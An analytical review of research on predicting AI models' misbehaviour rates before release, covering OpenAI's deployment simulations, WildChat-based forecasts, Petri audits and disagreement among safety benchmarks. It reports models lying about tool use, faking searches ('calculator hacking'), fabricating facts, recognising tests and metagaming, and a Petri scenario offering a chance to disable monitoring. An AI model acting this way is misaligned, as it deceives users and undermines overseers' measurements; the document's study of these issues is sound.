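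OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4 alone, the median error was about a factor of 1.5 for both the simulation and the previous rate.

What a developer wants from a simulation is the change from one model to the next, and there the results were mixed. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

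| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, which nobody could have done from the previous rate. It also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. Across the 20 kinds, the correlation between the forecast change and the real change, both on a logarithmic scale, is only 0.39. Without calculator hacking it is 0.73. (Both changes start from the same measured GPT-5.2 rate, so errors in that rate push these two figures up somewhat.)

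#### The preregistered tests

For the formal tests, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the outcome:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where N is the number of real replies and K the number that the grader marked. Lower is better. They averaged the difference between two methods over all the kinds of misbehaviour and asked how easily chance could produce it. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. With nine kinds there are 512 ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one, so p = 24/512 = 0.0469.

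That is the final figure for the comparison with difficult prompts, and it has a history. Win counts and p-values for each version of the forecasts appear in the edition of the paper that Williams and colleagues released in June:

| Forecasts | Against difficult prompts | Against the previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March | better for 7 of 9, p = 0.135 | better for 11 of 20, p = 0.642 |
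| Filed on 20 April | better for 8 of 9, p = 0.006 | better for 12 of 20, p = 0.199 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | better for 6 of 9, p = 0.0469 | better for 11 of 20, p = 0.6567 |

The corrections fixed a programming error that had weakened the difficult-prompt forecasts and a wrong figure for GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, entered as 74 instead of 267.7. Both made the simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect the researchers of trying to get a favorable result. But they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, and they don't present 0.0469 as confirmatory. The original March forecasts were not significantly better than the difficult-prompt forecasts.

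Nearly all of the simulation's final advantage over difficult prompts came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. GPT-5.4 had failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing or extremism, so the fitted lines forecast rates of 0.7 and 0.1 per 100,000, respectively. The real rates were 11.4 and 4.6. A model's scores on the difficult prompts can also change after its release. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 failed 16.3% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave the figure as 1.0%. OpenAI explains that it retests the latest versions of its older models and that results vary, but a line fitted to scores that change this much can't be very reliable.

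The main hypothesis failed when the simulation was compared with the previous rate. The value of 0.6567 is not evidence that the simulation is better overall, or that the two methods are equally good. The scoring rule gives the most weight to common misbehaviour, and the result depends on a few common kinds. Excluding fabricated facts makes the average favour the simulation, while excluding lying about tools moves the average much further against it.

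Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation was closer than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 others. Those 11 matter most to a developer, but selecting them favours the simulation, because it guarantees that the previous rate was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 each time.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

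The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned a kind of cheating that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call *calculator hacking*. Their simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

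A forecast can go wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real one, for example if a browser tool responds differently. It can also go wrong because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

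r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

Only the conversations differ in the first bracket, and only the setting differs in the second. The two errors can offset each other. If the setting made a rate three times too low and the old conversations made it 1.5 times too high, the forecast would be two times too low. A researcher who saw only the total error would think both parts were more accurate than they were.

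The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful setting, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the setting must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software running the model differed from the software in the real product. They say they have since fixed this.

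This is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can fix a simulator but can't control what people will ask next month. But the researchers made this split for only one release, between two similar models three months apart. Users may change their habits far more when a model gains a new ability. Rates also drift while the same model stays in use. The next section covers this drift and a version of the method that starts from WildChat's public conversations.

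#### Simulating tools

The setting is hardest to reproduce for an AI agent, which may take hundreds of actions on files and networks that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had a second model simulate the results of the agent's actions. A GPT-5.4 judge compared a real and a simulated ending side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, once the second model could consult the original session, the code as it had stood at the time, records of past tool results and read-only network services. The researchers had tuned the simulator over eight rounds, partly against this judge, so a different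 judge might do better.

#### Later releases

When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, OpenAI still called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) put the median error from the setting at a factor of 1.2. OpenAI now compared one simulation with another, so that biases common to both would cancel out, and forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5. But it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. Building a record of forecasts and outcomes requires keeping the measurement method fixed long enough to score them, which is difficult while engineers keep improving the simulator.

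### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make a test score misleading even if the test covers the right situations. Suppose model A misbehaves in 2% of real conversations and model B in 4%, but each behaves perfectly when it recognises a test. If A recognises half of the test prompts, it fails 1% of the test. If B recognises 90% of them, it fails only 0.4% and looks safer than A, although it misbehaves twice as often in real use. If both recognised every prompt, neither would fail, and the test would provide no information about how often they misbehave in real use.

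Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They had a separate copy of the model judge whether each transcript came from a test or real use. A monitoring program searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, for explicit statements that this was a test of its alignment. A second monitor looked for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

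| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
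| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The conventional tests were almost always recognisable, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The first column measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about tests while it worked. The copy nearly always identified the mathematics problems as tests, for example, but they prompted little metagaming. Thinking about a test also doesn't necessarily change what the model does, though monitors judged that such thoughts influenced its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulation.

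The simulated conversations were close to real ones on all three measures, as expected, since real users had written the prompts. The averages could still hide a difference in the few conversations where misbehaviour is likely. A reader raised this in a comment on the forum post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and a reply suggested that models tend to mention tests when a tool fails or something else unexpected happens. If so, a model would mention tests less often in a simulation where the tools were unusually reliable.

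The simulation may have predicted misbehavior rates better than the difficult prompts did because of how OpenAI chose those prompts. It picked ones that earlier models had failed on, and a new model may fail on different ones. Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain the difference, since the difficult prompts also came from real users, and they were not among the tests in the table.

### Graded replies and serious incidents

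A GPT-5 model graded the replies both before and after release, using the same instructions. This makes the two rates comparable, but a forecast can match the measured rate even when both include the grader's mistakes. GPT-5.4's measured rates for unsafe self-harm content and extremism were 3.7 and 4.6 per 100,000. If the grader wrongly marked 2.5 of every 100,000 harmless replies in each category, more than half of the marked replies would be false alarms, and the forecast could still match the outcome. Such mistakes do happen. For example, OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score on difficult prompts about hate to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

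The grader also relies on the model's chain of thought to detect deception. It counts a claim as fabricated if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A future model that deceived users just as often but revealed less in its reasoning would have a lower measured rate, both in the simulation and in real use.

The sample of conversations was also incomplete. Williams and colleagues included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and use through OpenAI's API. Someone with a criminal plan or an embarrassing problem might well prefer a temporary chat. The forecasts also cover what the model writes before OpenAI's other safeguards act, so OpenAI expects users to see fewer violations than forecast.

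Each simulation covers a single reply. GPT-5.4 continues a conversation whose earlier answers came from GPT-5.2, whereas in real use its own answers would have shaped what the user said next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. That may hold for most kinds of misbehaviour but not for those that build up slowly. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance at three times the forecast rate, but the published results don't show whether longer simulations would have predicted this.

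The largest gap between these results and serious harm is frequency. The least common of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred 2.2 times per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, or about once in 45,000. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common to be detected reliably, at about one in 35,000. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. At one in 35,000, a sample of 700,000 would contain 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The evidence that it would notice one comes from GPT-5.1. The researchers showed afterwards that the audit would have caught that model's calculator hacking, but this behaviour was fairly common.

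A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct for it, much as Angell and colleagues corrected for altering their model. But oversampling can only draw on past conversations. If a failure depends on something the old model could not do, people would have had little reason to ask for it, so the old conversations may contain no message that triggers it.

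## Predicting current failures from old public conversations

OpenAI's simulations started from private conversations that were at most a few months old. Outside researchers have to use public collections, which are older. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the largest is WildChat, with 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether these chats can still predict how often much newer models misbehave. Both researchers work at OpenAI, so they could check the predictions against private records of real use.

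### How conditions of use change

*Non-stationarity* is change over time in the conditions of use, so that a relation found in one period may not hold in the next. Suppose a pharmacy tests its chatbot on questions customers asked in January. By May, customers ask more about hay fever and less about flu, so the inputs have changed. Then a manufacturer doubles the strength of a tablet, and the chatbot's advice to take two, which was harmless in January, becomes an overdose. This changes the relation between input and harm, even though the question and answer stay the same. The pharmacy might also switch to another model or edit the chatbot's standing instructions, which changes the system.

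If X is the input and Y is whether harm follows, a change in P(X) alone is called *covariate shift*, and a change in P(Y|X) is called *concept shift*. Usage varies, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of X and Y. Changing the system also alters P(Y|X), but the developer makes that change and knows when it happened.

The overall rate of misbehaviour is an average over kinds of use,

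R = Σ wₖ rₖ,

where wₖ is the share of use that is of kind k and rₖ is the misbehaviour rate within that kind. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 ordinary questions and in 110 of every 100,000 tasks that involve tools. When the developer tests it, tool tasks make up 10% of use, so the rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110, or 20 per 100,000. Two years later they make up half of all use, and the rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 110, or 60. The real rate has tripled although the model is no worse at either kind of task, and anyone who repeats the original test will get 20 again. If the developer had meanwhile cut both rates to a third, the test score would have improved from 20 to 6.7, while the real rate would still be 20.

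### How far prompts drifted within WildChat

WildChat covers 13 months, long enough for its users to change their habits. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided the English opening prompts into 12 consecutive periods and compared earlier prompts with later ones. Their main measure, MAUVE, runs from zero to one and is higher when two collections of text are more alike. It averaged 0.96 for random samples of WildChat and 0.54 for samples from different periods, and it fell as the time between periods grew. In the 30 pairs of prompts they read themselves, the later prompts tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format.

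They also trained small models on older prompts and compared their answers with those of models whose training included the newer period. A GPT-4o judge preferred the up-to-date model in 44% of comparisons and the outdated one in 37%, so a large drop in similarity went with a small drop in quality. Similarity was slightly higher, at 0.61, between groups of users sorted by how early they had joined and how much they wrote, yet models trained on one group and tested on another lost 88% of comparisons. The distance between two sets of prompts therefore poorly predicts how much a model's results will differ between them. These results are also about answer quality, which may change differently from the rate of misbehaviour.

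### What the old conversations predicted

Sheahan and Carroll ran the same kind of simulation on a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, with five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They measured the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour, almost the same list as in the main simulation study, and compared them with the rates in at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

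The same model wrote the replies on both sides of each comparison, so the study mainly tests the effect of changed inputs. It doesn't test whether a 2023 score still applies to 2026 models, because every model got a new score. It also can't detect a change in how often a bad reply hurts someone, because it counts only replies that the grader marked.

The predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11, in 95% of cases. A predicted rate of 20 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 2 to 220 per 100,000. The predictions can still distinguish common failures from rare ones, because the rates covered four orders of magnitude. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65. If the logarithms of two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is 0.40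 bits for a correlation of 0.65. OpenAI obtained a correlation of 0.91 using recent private conversations, which would give 1.27 bits, but that correlation covers fewer models.

Most of this information is about differences between kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI can already predict those differences well from its previous model's rates. Outsiders don't have those rates, so WildChat is more useful to them than to OpenAI.

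#### Telling models apart

Someone choosing between models needs to know which one misbehaves more. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their real rates and by their WildChat rates. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 kinds. For comparison, swapping the first and third models in a ranking of five produces a ranking that has a correlation of 0.6 with the original.

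The reported p-value of 0.00002 for this result is probably too low. It presumably comes from treating the 18 kinds of misbehaviour as independent evidence, but a model with generally careful training may rank well on many of them at once. Five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a test that shuffled the models in the same way for every kind of misbehaviour couldn't produce a p-value below 1/120, or about 0.008.

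Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise only for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. If each model is equally likely to be the better one and the forecasts are equally accurate in both cases, they provide about 0.06 bits of information per comparison. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

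GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking when tested on WildChat, although no conversation from 2023 could have contained it. It did this about as often on the old conversations as with real users. A new failure can therefore show up on old prompts if they contain the kind of request that triggers it, such as arithmetic.

#### Errors on agentic work

Sheahan and Carroll thought six of the 19 kinds of misbehaviour were most closely tied to *agentic* work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in many steps. These six include lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and promising to work in the background. The researchers report that errors were about 37 times larger for these six than for the other 13.

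The 37-fold difference in average error can't describe a typical prediction. A multiplicative error is at least one, so an average 37 times larger than another must be at least 37. But only about five of the 95 predictions, covering five models and 19 categories, missed by more than a factor of 11. If the figure is an ordinary average, a few very large misses must account for most of it. In the later comparison of three models, the mean error for all the misalignment categories, including these six, was 2.5. The direction of the result is better supported than its size, because a second measure that allows for chance in rare counts was also significantly worse for the six.

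One would expect WildChat to predict the real rates poorly, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so predictions for Codex could well be worse.

Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the mean error for misalignment rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Predictions of concealed uncertainty worsened most, with errors about three times as large. This makes sense because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the chain of thought expressed doubt.

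### Changes within a single deployment

A model's misbehaviour rate can also change during its deployment. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with how much rates changed from each model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent models, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

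This could mean that who was using the model, and for what, often mattered more than which of two similar models they were using. But OpenAI also edited the system prompt and made other adjustments during each deployment, so the system was changing too. Chance also adds variation. The GPT-5 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week, so a kind of misbehaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would appear 1.4 times a week on average. Even if the true rate never changed, about one week in four would have no cases and one in six would have three or more. The paper shows error bars for the weekly rates, but its comparison of medians doesn't appear to remove this noise.

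How recent the test conversations should be depends on what caused the variation. If users' requests drift within weeks, a developer should sample conversations from the last few weeks before a release. Williams and colleagues used longer periods, hoping to cover seasonal changes, but later suspected that newer data would have been better. If edits to the system prompt caused most of the variation, newer conversations would help less, and the developer would need to run the simulation with the current system prompt.

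The WildChat results suggest that the age of the conversations alone has a limited effect on prediction error for ordinary chat. Using conversations that were two to three years old and came from different users raised the mean error from 1.75 to 2.44.

### Agreement with Petri

OpenAI doesn't have other companies' records, so it can't check predictions for their models. Sheahan and Carroll instead compared WildChat results with those from Petri, an automated audit described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). An auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, plays the user, simulates the tools, and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the target model. A third model then scores the transcript. In one scenario, the target advises a hospital and finds a memo saying that administrators will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The target can also disable the monitoring. Anthropic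 has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

For the comparison, 15 models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. The Petri scores came from a chart in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). Leike works at Anthropic and calls automated auditing "very imperfect" but the best measure available. Sheahan and Carroll inferred some of the chart's model names from release dates. Eleven models appeared in both sets, and the rank correlation was 0.973. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs, as would happen if one model moved two places and the rest kept their order.

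This is surprising, because Petri's scenarios are invented, long and often extreme, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. One is that models differ in some general safety quality that affects both how they answer everyday questions and how they behave when the stakes are high. In that case, cheap tests on ordinary chats would provide information about serious failures. The other is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common failures, such as made-up facts or poor judgment about what to refuse. Then the two methods would agree because they measure similar things, and neither ranking would be much evidence about rare, serious failures.

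The second explanation is plausible because of how Petri computes its scores. An overall score is an average over scenarios, so it has the same form as the formula for R, with the scenario mix in place of the mix of uses. Suppose there are 111 scenarios, as in Petri's first release, and one of them offers a chance to sabotage a monitoring system. Model A declines and scores 0, but averages 0.30 on the other 110. Model B commits the sabotage and scores 1, but averages 0.20 on the rest. The overall scores are 0.30 for A and 0.21 for B, so B looks safer. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the share of scenarios that could elicit a given behaviour as "largely arbitrary", and advises readers to compare models instead of interpreting absolute scores. But comparisons also depend on the mix. If half the scenarios had involved sabotage, A would have looked safer.

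Release date may also explain why the two measures rank the models similarly. Newer models did better on both, and models from several companies improved over the same months. Any two scores that improve with release date will rank old and new models in a similar order, even if they measure different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would remove much of this effect, but few such comparisons are possible with eleven models.

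Petri can detect large differences between models. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, its "concerning" score was almost always higher for small models whose refusals had been removed than for the originals. But removing refusals affects ordinary requests as well as dangerous ones, so this result doesn't separate the two explanations either. A better test would score only the scenarios about serious failures and check whether WildChat still predicts those scores among models that do equally well on common failures.

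Bias in the judge is a smaller worry. When Anthropic compared judges, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Sheahan and Carroll repeated their ranking with o3 as the judge, and only five of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The ranking's close match with a chart from Anthropic is better evidence that bias didn't determine the order.

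Both scores come from tests, so even perfect agreement between them would not show that either predicts harm. The same is true of agreement among public benchmarks.

### Remedies and their assumptions

The most direct remedy is newer data. This assumes that next month's use will resemble last month's, an assumption that fails when a product gains a new ability. Newer public data exist for agentic work. By September 2026, *SWE-chat* (2026) had collected more than 229,000 prompts and two million tool calls from people using coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier part of that collection with another source, for 20,574 sessions. Both cover developers with public code, who may work differently from a bank's programmers. A company with private records would have to check how well such data predict its own rates, as OpenAI did with WildChat.

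*Reweighting* changes how much each old conversation counts. In the earlier example, an analyst who learned that tool tasks had grown from 10% to 50% of use would multiply their weight by five, reduce the weight of ordinary questions to match, and get the correct rate of 60 per 100,000. This requires knowing the current mix, which companies could publish without revealing any conversations, and it requires the rate within each kind of use to stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives this second requirement as the defining assumption of covariate shift. The assumption may well fail here, because "coding" in 2023 often meant asking about a pasted function, whereas a coding agent in 2026 may edit a whole project.

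Reweighting also needs enough old examples. Suppose tool tasks make up 0.1% of an old sample of 100,000, or 100 examples, and 20% of current use. If the model misbehaves in none of the 100, they add nothing to the estimated overall rate, but a single failure among them adds 200 per 100,000. Reweighting doesn't help if the relation between input and harm has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which compares methods for estimating rates under changed conditions, reports no known method for that case.

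Continued monitoring assumes less about the future. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only under the full range of real use, and proposes finding them from how users respond. Monitoring can detect all three forms of non-stationarity if the developer keeps the grading fixed and records the outcomes that matter. A monitor that only grades replies would miss the change in the tablets' strength.

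Detecting a change also requires enough cases. Suppose a misbehaviour rate triples from 5 to 15 per 100,000 replies. A developer who grades 100,000 replies a week and raises an alarm at ten or more cases would have a 93% chance of catching the change in the first week, with false alarms in about 3% of normal weeks. With 14,000 replies a week and an alarm at three or more cases, the false-alarm rate would be about the same, but the chance of catching the change in the first week would fall to 35%. If a failure went from one in ten million replies to three in ten million, even the larger sample would contain no cases in 97% of weeks after the change.

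## Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another

Researchers can't check most safety benchmarks against real-world harm because nobody has the outcome data, but they can check the benchmarks against each other. Two scores that both predict the same harm well must rank models in a fairly similar order, so if their rankings disagree strongly, at least one of them doesn't predict that harm well.

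### The limit that disagreement sets

Let X and Z be two safety scores, and let Y measure how rarely each model causes some harm. Put all three on a scale with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If X and Z each have a correlation of a with Y, then

X = aY + √(1 − a²) E and Z = aY + √(1 − a²) F,

where E and F are the parts of the two scores that are uncorrelated with the harm, put on the same scale. Multiplying the two equations and averaging over models gives the correlation between the scores:

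r = a² + (1 − a²) corr(E, F).

Since corr(E, F) can't be lower than −1, r must be at least 2a² − 1. Solving for a gives

a ≤ √((1 + r) / 2).

Two scores with a correlation of 0.2 therefore can't both have a correlation with the harm above √0.6, or about 0.77. One of them could still match the harm perfectly, in which case the other would have a correlation of 0.2 with it. The same limit holds for rank correlations, because they are ordinary correlations between ranks.

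The correlation can reach the limit of 0.77 only if E and F are exact opposites. If they are unrelated, r equals a², so a correlation of 0.2 between the scores means that each correlates with the harm at only 0.45. If the scores share some of their errors, for example because the same program grades both tests, a is lower still. Adding benchmarks also lowers the limit. For k scores whose average correlation with each other is r, the limit is √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k), which is 0.53 for ten scores when r is 0.2.

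Agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either one measures real-world harm, because both may reward the same unrelated feature. In the equation for r, a can be zero while r is 0.9, as long as E and F are nearly the same. The WildChat and Petri rankings may agree for a similar reason.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a new test should agree with other tests of the same attribute (*convergent validity*) and agree less with tests of different attributes (*discriminant validity*). For example, people's rankings on a new anxiety questionnaire should be close to their rankings on existing ones, and less close to their rankings on a vocabulary test.

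Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted both checks to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into eleven concepts, such as reasoning, refusal and bias, based on what their creators said they measured. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks. They left out eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four of these, the best model scored barely higher than the median one, and results on the other four depended on whether models wrote their answers in the expected format.

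Capability benchmarks for the same concept mostly agreed with each other, but safety benchmarks often didn't. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. Many correlations were close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection. The gap between capability and safety correlations was wider for models released since October 2024 (0.38) than for older ones (0.21), so weak early models don't explain it.

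Answers to individual questions showed a similar pattern. The researchers predicted whether a model would pass a given question using either one hidden ability shared by two benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same concept and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

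Some of the agreement between benchmarks came from the format of the tests. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the grader was a better predictor of their similarity than whether they measured the same concept. Bias tests had a related problem, in that the average correlation between one benchmark's gender and race scores was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between gender scores from different benchmarks. A shared format raises the correlation between two scores without making either of them better at predicting harm.

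Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ can reflect how well a model reasons as well as how biased it is. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The passage doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more strongly correlated with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). By their count, BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI used for the release of GPT-5, and the only one that Anthropic used for the release of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

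Weak agreement can also come from random error, which lowers the correlation between two tests even if they measure the same thing. That might excuse a benchmark's designers, but it doesn't help someone choosing a model, because the score they see includes the error and the limit on *a* applies to that score.

### Four tests of AI agents

*Safety, or Just Capability?* examines whether a company choosing a model for an AI agent could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. It reports results from four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Only five models have AgentDojo results, but 18 have results for all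 three of the other benchmarks.

| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Each of the first three models ranks first of all 18 on one benchmark, so the company's choice would depend on which benchmark it used. Llama-3.1-8B ranks first on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so part of this small model's high score may come from its inability to complete the tasks.

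The audit found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm with seven models, but it disappeared when the audit grew to 18. A quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation across all 18 models is also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models can move it to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

If the correlation between the two scores is −0.64, as estimated from seven models, they can't both have a correlation above 0.42 with the same harm. At the 18-model estimate of +0.02, that limit is 0.71, and it ranges from 0.62 to 0.83 depending on which developer's models are left out. With so few models, the limit is only a rough guide.

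The audit also found a fault in R-Judge's main metric, the *F1 score*. It combines *precision*, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with *recall*, the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 score is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although their labels distinguished safe from unsafe records to some extent and the constant answer gives no information about any record. This is the reverse of the problem with Finley's accuracy, because F1 here rewards raising the alarm every time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records labelled correctly, gives the constant answer 0.5, the same as guessing.

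### Scores near the ceiling

Benchmarks can also disagree because the models' scores differ too little. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four sets of harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford researchers. On three of them, the leaderboard's 81 models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average. Such crowding is common. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were bunched together.

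The mutual information between a score and an event can't exceed the entropy of either. If 95% of models get full marks on a test and the other 5% all get the same lower mark, the score has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and the test can't provide more information than that about anything. That might be enough for a rare harm if the 5% are the models that cause it.

Random error is often a bigger problem. Suppose the true pass rates of a group of models average 93%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and a test has 100 independent prompts. Chance would add an error with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points to each score, so only about 38% of the variance in scores would reflect real differences between the models. Two such tests of the same attribute would have a correlation of 0.38, and neither could have a correlation above 0.62 with any harm.

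The fourth set, HarmBench, still distinguished between the models, with an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which models passed which items. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden results. The best statistical model with a single tendency had an average error (log-loss) of 0.322. A statistical model with three tendencies, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, had an error of 0.258 and did better in all five repetitions. One with seven tendencies did about equally well, so the researchers don't claim that there are exactly three.

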